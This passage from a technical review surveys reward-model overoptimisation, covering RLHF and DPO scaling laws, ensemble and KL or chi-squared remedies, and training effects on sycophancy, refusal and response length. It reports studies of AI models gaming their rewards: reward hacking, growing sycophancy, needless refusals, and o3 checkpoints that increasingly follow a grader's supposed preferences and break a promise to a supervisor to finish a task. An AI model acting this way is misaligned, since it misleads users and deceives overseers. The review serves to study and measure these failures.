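In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls under DPO and similar methods, which train directly on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons and seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured quality by win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set.

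Under a loose KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after about 25% of a single pass through the data. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. The models got worse while still training on new comparisons, whereas overfitting usually comes from repeating the same examples too many times. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately.

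The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, has the same form as their best-of-n law and fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve when quality is plotted against d, but they are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

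Response length is an obvious possible cause of the decline, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its data. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the problem worse. They also found that length predicted the reward implied by the model's own probabilities most strongly in the smallest model and under the tightest KL limits, so a model with little room to change seems to rely on the simplest feature available. Removing length from the reward still leaves the model free to exploit other features.

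Rafailov and colleagues attribute this rise and fall in quality to the comparisons constraining the model too little. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% or 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody has judged C. Rafailov and colleagues tested three methods on a toy problem with a single recorded preference, and all three moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

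The three methods differ in a way that matters for the comparison with control, but all of them use the margin, which is the change in the preferred response's log-probability over training minus the change in the rejected response's.

- DPO always gains something from a wider margin, although less and less.
- SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches a fixed size.
- IPO penalises margins on both sides of a fixed size, so it pushes back when the margin is too wide.

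DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO, the only one of the three whose training pressure reverses, was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. This is one comparison on one task, and IPO targets a margin between responses, not the rate of a behaviour.

### Later replications and a few surprises

The same rise and fall has since appeared in quite different kinds of training. *RePO* (2025) introduces a preference-training method that has no reference model, so it has no KL divergence to plot. The method's GPT-4 win rates follow the same law when plotted against the average margin between preferred and rejected responses.

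Some developers now score responses with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, but quality can still fall as a model is optimised against them. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a different set of problems peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined over the next 360 steps while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

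Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that give their verdicts in text. They trained models to write stories and rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that had learned from Reddit votes. Some of the smaller proxy judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, yet the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the writer and its reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the earlier version would win about 85% of the time.

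These results cast some doubt on the idea that a more accurate reward model is safer. In one series, a judge with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed test trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on old stories is apparently a poor guide to its accuracy on the stories a model learns to write. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

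Another result fits poorly with the original study, in which Gao and colleagues found that the gold rewards of 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL divergence. When Raychev and colleagues used the reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked near step 130, a 4-billion one near step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of their runs. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the second suggests that a more capable model can find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

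Not every run declined. With verdict-only judges, several writers were still at or near their best at the end. Loosening the KL constraint raised both the gold and proxy ratings. Those runs had moved less than one nat from the reference model on the exported measurements, so they may not have reached their peak.

The gold judge also missed some flaws. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the verdict-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Even while the gold score rises, a model can be overoptimising for the gold judge's preferences too.

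### Ensembles and pessimism

If quality falls because the proxy overrates unfamiliar responses, one remedy is to score each response with several proxies and distrust a high score when the proxies' scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

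Suppose five reward models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, only because one model gave it a 7. Ranking by lowest score puts the second response ahead, 2.5 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts it ahead, 2.5 to 1, because the first response's scores have a variance of 4 and the second's have none.

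Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average showed some when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

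In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced the fall in quality but did not remove it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited its performance.

Ensembles can fail because models trained on the same data can be wrong in the same way. Dai and colleagues tried ensembles of four, with a different gold model and a larger language model, and still saw overoptimisation. Their own method, which doesn't rely on disagreement between models, assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data do not support and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. With this method, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxy sizes they tried. However, the language model can't learn good answers outside the region that the data cover.

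*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training the reward model against the language model, so that the reward model learns to give low scores to whatever the language model currently exploits. It warns that too much pessimism makes training discard good behaviour as well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores, and uses that distribution to derive a corrected reward that standard training can use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the rule of taking the lowest score in an ensemble to DPO, where each model's probabilities imply an estimate of the reward.

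All of these remedies change the measurement instead of slowing or damping training, which would be the natural fix for a controller that overshoots.

### Whether the curve is an overshoot

A true overshoot requires a target inside the loop. These experiments have no such target for the gold reward, because the optimiser never receives the gold model's scores. The quantity inside the loop is the proxy reward, which is still rising when the gold reward peaks, so it has not passed its own optimum.

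One could try to rescue the comparison by calling the peak's position, d*, a hidden setpoint. Training does pass it. But in the runs of Gao and colleagues the KL divergence rose more or less steadily throughout, and no force pulled the model back toward d* once it had gone by. (A KL penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, much as stopping the run would.)

The fitted laws include the distance travelled but have no term for speed. If they are right, halving the learning rate, which corresponds to the gain, should make the peak arrive later in training but leave its height and its KL divergence about the same. In an underdamped controller, lowering the gain would reduce the overshoot. Plotting quality against KL for runs with several learning rates would be an easy way to check.

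Quality also rises and then falls as n increases in best-of-n sampling, and this is the clearest evidence against low damping as the cause. Each value of n uses fresh samples from the same unchanged model, so nothing carries over from n = 100 to n = 1,000, and the process has no momentum or delay.

Even a second turn in such a curve would not prove oscillation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and a fall, a fall and a rise, and immediate decline. Its theorem that no curve can have more turns, for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Suppose the good responses are those between the 65th and 75th percentiles of proxy score, plus the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good one is 10% at n = 1, 15% at n = 3, 2% at n = 20 and 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does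 hold if true quality, plotted against proxy score, turns at most once. If true quality turns more often, the best-of-n curve can also turn more than once, even without feedback.

A biased sensor explains the evidence much better. It accounts for why larger proxies and more data weaken the fall in quality, and why the proxy is less accurate on the responses that training leads the model to produce. The bias causes harm only if it is larger for some responses than for others, because training can then push the model towards the responses that are overrated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score does no harm.

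If the reward model is at fault, retraining it should help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest model's responses, labelled by a gold reward model, and trained a new proxy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the model was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original each time kept positive scores even at large distances from it. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and the improvements tailed off after about three rounds.

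Gao and colleagues had predicted that, if every round has the same α and β and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold reward by β · d · log k. The formula assumes that each round continues from where the previous one ended. In practice, that arrangement did worst. Models that continued from an overoptimised predecessor did not recover, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero, even with a fresh reward model each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses, which leaves reinforcement learning with few different responses to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst cases still did not recover.

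## How far trained behaviours pass their intended level

An average quality score can hide what happens to a single behaviour. In the story-writing experiment of Raychev and colleagues, one model at its peak gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line. Showing that a behaviour has gone too far requires measuring it during training and comparing it with the intended level. Researchers now measure single behaviours quite often, but they seldom state an intended rate in advance, so people usually judge afterwards whether a behaviour went too far.

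For a behaviour nobody wants, such as endorsing a user's false belief, the intended rate is presumably zero. If training raises the rate from 12% to 32%, it has moved the model away from the target, not past it. Refusals and long answers are different, because a model can produce too few of them as well as too many.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Early evidence was mixed on whether preference training contributes to it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before any preference training, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy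 in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave reason to suspect the preference data, because responses that matched a user's views were more likely to win comparisons, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report a curve from within a single training stage. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 1,000 steps using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Another model scored the responses against a rubric. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these might lead the scoring model to reward agreement. Each value had one rubric that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The rubric for social harmony favoured responses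 that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then tested checkpoints on 3,328 fixed prompts and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim should have been challenged. The average gap between the two kinds of run was 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. After step 250 it grew by about a quarter of a point per hundred steps and showed no sign of levelling off.

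A constant bias in the reward would produce this, but the effect is small. At the end, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% under the rubrics that stressed the values, 36.9% under their opposites and 37.9% under a neutral rubric. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

Human comparisons also vary in how much they favour agreement. In two older data sets, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In a newer set, collected from people in five countries, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one data set to 2.3 points against it in another.

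### Comparing one training stage with the next

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, so others can see when a behaviour appears. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference training comes next, often with DPO, and is sometimes followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

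Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, and the average rise in those four was 4.2 percentage points. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger rise in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models.

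| Behaviour and model | Measured by | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer, OLMo 3 7B | Blank and colleagues | 12% | 32% | About the same |
| Gives up a correct answer, OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up a correct answer, Tülu 3 8B | Yang and colleagues | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
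| Gives up a correct answer, SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Sides with the user's opinion, OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with the user's opinion, Tülu 3 8B | Yang and colleagues | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sides with the user's opinion, SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The first two rows cover the same general behaviour, sycophancy, in the same model, but the rate nearly triples in one and hardly changes in the other. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and averaged over 11 ways of challenging the answer. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, followed by four increasingly forceful rebuttals. How far training appears to have moved sycophancy therefore depends heavily on the test.

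Each training stage has its own data and objective, so the decreases in the table are not returns towards a setpoint. OLMo's largest rise in opinion-matching, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training ended.

Blank and colleagues also traced the rise to how OLMo's preference pairs were built. In nearly half of them, a large model had written the preferred response and a tiny model the rejected one. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels swapped produced 0.6%. A search of the full data set found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them showed sycophantic agreement. The developers had selected for sycophancy unintentionally while selecting for quality, much like the hitchhiking traits that Soubki and colleagues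 studied.

Six other preference objectives raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. One was IPO, so its target for the margin between responses evidently does not limit sycophancy.

Tülu 3's official preference stage slightly lowered sycophancy on the test that Blank and colleagues used. When they retrained the same supervised checkpoint on response pairs from the large and tiny models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. A preference stage can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which responses are marked as preferred.

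Studies also disagree partly because whether a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly it favours that answer and how far a user's claim moves it. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. If a model favours its answer by 3 units of log-odds and a wrong suggestion shifts it by 2, the answer stays the same, but it would flip if the lead were only 1. Across the 13 checkpoints they tested, post-training multiplied this lead by roughly two to twenty. The post-trained models changed their answers less often when a question contained a wrong suggestion, even though the suggestion shifted their log-odds at least as much.

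The pattern was different in conversation. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while later checkpoints gave them up more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when optimising a reward increases agreement with false beliefs. They start from the best possible solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which the trained model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. For a prompt that states a false belief, divide the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's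 agreeing responses, and M_correct the same average over its correcting ones. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before · M_agree / M_correct

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, β is 0.25, and every agreeing response scores half a point more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the rate rises to 65%. With β = 0.1 it would rise to 97%.

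When the penalty is strong, the direction of the shift depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few responses with very high scores can change the direction. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of the correcting responses score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. A reference model that agrees half the time would settle at 70% agreement with β = 1, at 60% with β = 0.5 and at 20% with β = 1/3. Agreement rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, even though the process has no target for agreement.

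The reward model's bias towards agreement comes from the comparisons, but agreement can win most of them without producing that bias. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. However, the reward model has to give the bad responses very low scores to fit their losses, so the average reward for agreeing ends up about 0.09 points below the average for correcting. Light optimisation against this reward would therefore make the language model less sycophantic.

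Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of several thousand prompts and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as n grew and reduced it on the rest. An overall rate combines the two groups, which may be one reason preference training sometimes seems to have no effect on sycophancy. The measured bias may partly reflect tone, because the generating model was given different instructions for agreeing and correcting.

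Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · ln(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the example with β = 0.25, λ is 0.5 points, and the rate of agreement returns to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected model is closest in KL divergence to the model that uncorrected training produces. In practice, they suggest using one λ for all prompts, since finding a separate one for each would take a lot of computation.

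The correction does put a ceiling on agreement into the objective, but it sets that ceiling at the reference model's level. If the reference model endorses 60% of false beliefs, the trained model may do the same. This is a serious limitation because Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy is usually well established before preference training. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training, although they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

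### Refusal

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to correct an assistant that avoided harm by being evasive. The method replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgements, based on a short list of principles, and was partly meant to make the assistant explain its objections instead of dodging the question. With too much training, the models became harsh and relied on stock phrases. Readers could recognise this as excessive, but the training objective did not specify how harsh the responses should be.

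A single refusal rate is a poor measure of whether a model refuses too much. Given 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, a model that refuses all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones has a refusal rate of 50%, and so does a model that refuses half of each. Researchers therefore track two errors, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The intended rate of each is zero, but reducing one can increase the other. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tracks both in Qwen3-8B over successive passes through the training data. It measures needless refusals with XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that look unsafe, similar to the question about killing Python processes that Claude 2.1 refused.

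Refusals can also be a poor measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose harmful responses became rarer between the first and fifth pass through an instruction data set, while its overall compliance rose. The model could comply with a request and still give a safe answer, so a team that judged safety by refusals would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more dangerous.

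Both of these studies used other kinds of fine-tuning, so they are better evidence of how to measure refusal than of how far preference training pushes it. OpenAI gave o3 refusal training, but for GPT-5 Thinking it switched to "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it also trained two models that differed only in which of these kinds of training they received, because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many other ways.

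Of the behaviours discussed here, refusal comes closest to having a stated target, because Claude 2.1's developers wrote a balance into their data guidelines. But the guidelines do not make the training pressure reverse when the model reaches that balance. None of this evidence shows refusals passing an intended rate and then returning to it within a run. The lack of a target in training explains the excess more simply, especially if the reward penalises harmful answers more reliably than needless refusals.

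### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward during RLHF in three settings. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model in later evaluations. The paper traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily learn a preference for length from the comparisons. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reported a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 responses.

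Some of the extra length may have been wanted. If a reward for length alone improves the evaluation results, either the longer answers were better or the evaluation had the same bias as the reward model. Deciding which is true requires judging how long the answers should have been.

Whether response length levels off depends on how the reward changes with length. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.2 points. Going from 200 to 400 words then adds 0.4 points, which means the reward model predicts that the longer response will be preferred 60% of the time. Going from 4,000 to 4,200 words also adds 0.4 points, so the incentive to write more never weakens. Length would stop growing only when something else limited it, such as the KL penalty or a token cap. A plateau at the cap would resemble a heater running at full power, which can hold a room at a steady temperature below its setpoint.

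If the reward instead peaked at 400 words and then declined, training would favour shorter responses beyond that length. The reward model would contain a length setpoint that nobody had chosen. The shape of the curve therefore matters, but earlier methods for removing length bias often assumed a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to fit this curve before removing the bias. In DPO pairs selected with the corrected reward model, the preferred and rejected responses were closer in length than in pairs selected with other methods.

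Responses can also get longer when the reward has no length bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes how this happens in GRPO, which gives each response a positive or negative advantage based on how its reward compares with the average for the same prompt. The algorithm then divides the advantage equally among the response's tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalised by 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but by only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while for correct answers it favours short ones. A better reward model would not fix this, because the effect comes from how the algorithm divides the advantage.

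### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because following either one produces the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents implying, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. They reversed the preferences for a second copy. If both copies use the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model follows the grader's preferences over users'.

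They applied this method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so it was not preference training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader generally rose during the run. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations but weaker and less consistent on the other two.

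In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This difference is more informative than either rate alone because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

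OpenAI presumably wanted its models to keep such promises whatever the grader rewarded, but the reward contained no term for that. The general trend across the four checkpoints was upward, though there may have been a brief reversal between them. The best explanation is a steady pressure to pay attention to the grader, which ordinary scores could not reveal. Doing so helps on many tasks, and it does no harm as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Training that explicitly rewards cheating on tests strengthens the tendency further. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

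### When the correction causes the opposite fault

The rate of sycophancy can't fall below zero, so if a correction goes too far, the excess has to appear in some other measurement. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for this with 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, adding a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer. Models that had simply learned to be sceptical of users sometimes rejected the right answer.

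SMART, the method this work proposes, is meant to teach models to weigh a suggestion instead of distrusting it. The three models trained with it accepted 64.8%, 72.1% and 79.6% of correct suggestions. Prompting a Llama 2 model to reason step by step gave a higher acceptance rate than SMART (75.2% against 72.1%) but did little to protect it from wrong suggestions. Even with SMART, models rejected about 20% to 35% of valid corrections. How much of that was due to training depends on how many they would have rejected before it.

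Many sycophancy tests can't detect this problem. The test Blank and colleagues used includes only questions that the model first answers correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. The 0.6% rate after they swapped the labels could therefore reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Yao and colleagues similarly point out that firmness protects a model's wrong answers from correction as well as its right answers from bad suggestions.

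Sycophancy and the tendency to accept answers from reliable sources also seem to be linked in models not specially trained against sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt an answer that a user endorses with how often they adopt one from a source described as reliable. Half of the questions are ones the model initially gets wrong, so changing its answer can be an improvement. The two rates moved together across models, and also when the experimenters tried to suppress sycophancy through instructions or by altering the model's internal activity.

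Training a model to be less sycophantic may also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. A sycophancy score alone would keep improving as this happened, so a better test would track both sycophancy and needless disagreement through the same training run. If needless disagreement began to rise only when sycophancy was already close to zero, stopping earlier would avoid most of it. If both began to change in the first few steps, every checkpoint would trade one fault for the other, and developers would need a different reward or different data.

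## What the KL penalty does and does not hold in place

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against training that goes too far. The level at which it holds a behaviour depends on the reward as well as on its coefficient β, so an error in the reward affects the finished model.

### The resting point

Take one prompt and two possible responses, A and B, and suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from A to B. The average reward changes in proportion to r(B) − r(A), and the KL divergence in proportion to ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)] − ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)]. At the best solution no such move helps, so the change in reward equals β times the change in divergence:

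r(B) − r(A) = β · (ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)] − ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)])

This holds for every pair of responses, so ln[π/π_ref] must equal r/β plus a constant. The best solution is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier for that condition. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response.

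Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the trained model and π*. The target of training with a KL penalty is therefore an entire distribution over responses. They interpret this training as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

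Nobody chooses the behaviour rates in π*, however. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to medical questions advise the user to see a doctor, and its developers want 20%. If every answer with this advice scores Δr points more than every answer without it, the odds formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy reduces to

odds after training = odds before · exp(Δr/β)

The odds have to rise from 5:95 to 20:80, a factor of 4.75, so Δr/β must be ln 4.75, or 1.56. With β = 0.1, that requires a gap of 0.156 points. If the developers have estimated the gap correctly, the rate settles at 20%. If the real gap is twice their estimate, the odds rise by a factor of 4.75 squared and the rate settles at 54%.

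A small error in the comparisons is enough to do this. A gap of 0.156 points means people prefer an answer with the advice 54% of the time, and a gap twice as large means 58%. The team would need roughly 700 comparisons relevant to this one behaviour to tell those two percentages apart with reasonable confidence.

The one-behaviour model of training shows how the penalty creates a resting point. Write z₀ for the behaviour's logit in the reference model. Gradient ascent then gives

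dz/dt = η · p(1 − p) · [Δr − β(z − z₀)]

The reward pushes z upwards with a constant force, and the penalty pulls it back more strongly the further it goes, like a spring with a weight hanging from it. In control terms, the penalty is a proportional controller with a gain of β and a setpoint of 5%, the reference model's rate. The reward is a steady disturbance, and everything the model learns from it is steady-state error, so an integral term that removed the error would also undo the training.

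Plain gradient ascent with small steps doesn't overshoot this resting point, and a run may end before reaching it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared trained models with the calculated optimum for a known reward. After 2 million sampled continuations, the models still fell well short of the optimal reward, although longer training closed most of the gap.

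### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the penalty improves quality. They ran reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths, using a language model and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much like stopping the run early.

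At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, because π* has the highest average proxy reward available at its distance from the reference model. But there was no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore switched the penalty off for their other experiments.

They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before a run. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also has an implicit penalty that discourages large moves away from a recent copy of the model. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually go. The implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

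### Stricter penalties and moving references

Later work suggests that the form of the penalty matters too. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. The χ² penalty often led to a higher true reward, and its results tended to depend less on the penalty's exact strength.

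KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the trained and reference models, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Raising a behaviour from 5% to 20% gives a KL of 0.14 nats and a χ² of 0.47. Raising one from 0.1% to 10% gives a KL of 0.37 nats and a χ² of 9.8. The second change is less than three times as large as the first when measured by KL, but about 21 times as large when measured by χ².

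Penalizing rare responses heavily makes sense because the reward model has seen few of them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) points out that χ², unlike KL, measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference model's responses to the trained model's. If the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is ε, the average size of the error on the trained model's responses is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). With ε = 0.1 points, this limit is 0.12 points for the first change and 0.33 for the second.

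For a single behaviour, the χ² penalty also has a different resting point:

p = p₀ + Δr · p₀(1 − p₀)/(2β)

where p₀ is the rate in the reference model. The change in the rate is now proportional to the reward gap, as long as the result stays between 0 and 100%. In the medical example, suppose the developers choose each penalty's strength so that the rate will settle at 20% if their estimate of the gap is right.

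| Real reward gap, relative to the estimate | Final rate with a KL penalty | Final rate with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 12.5% |
| As estimated | 20% | 20% |
| Twice | 54% | 35% |
| Three times | 85% | 50% |

Halving the strength of the penalty has the same effect as doubling the gap, which may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues found χ² more forgiving. The χ² penalty reduces the damage from an error in the reward, but it contains no more information than the KL penalty about the rate the developers want.

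Another approach is the reference reset, which replaces the reference model during the run with a copy of the current model, so that the penalty measures distance from that copy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets improved results on a summarisation task and led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate. These regions were also flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights had less effect on the reward.

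They then aimed for flat regions directly by penalising the size of the reward's gradient, which worked better than a KL penalty in several kinds of reinforcement learning. In one run without the new penalty, a small model was learning mathematics from another model's verdicts, and its true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from experiments like these. If they are right, the model's quality depends on where training takes it as well as on how far it moves from its starting point.

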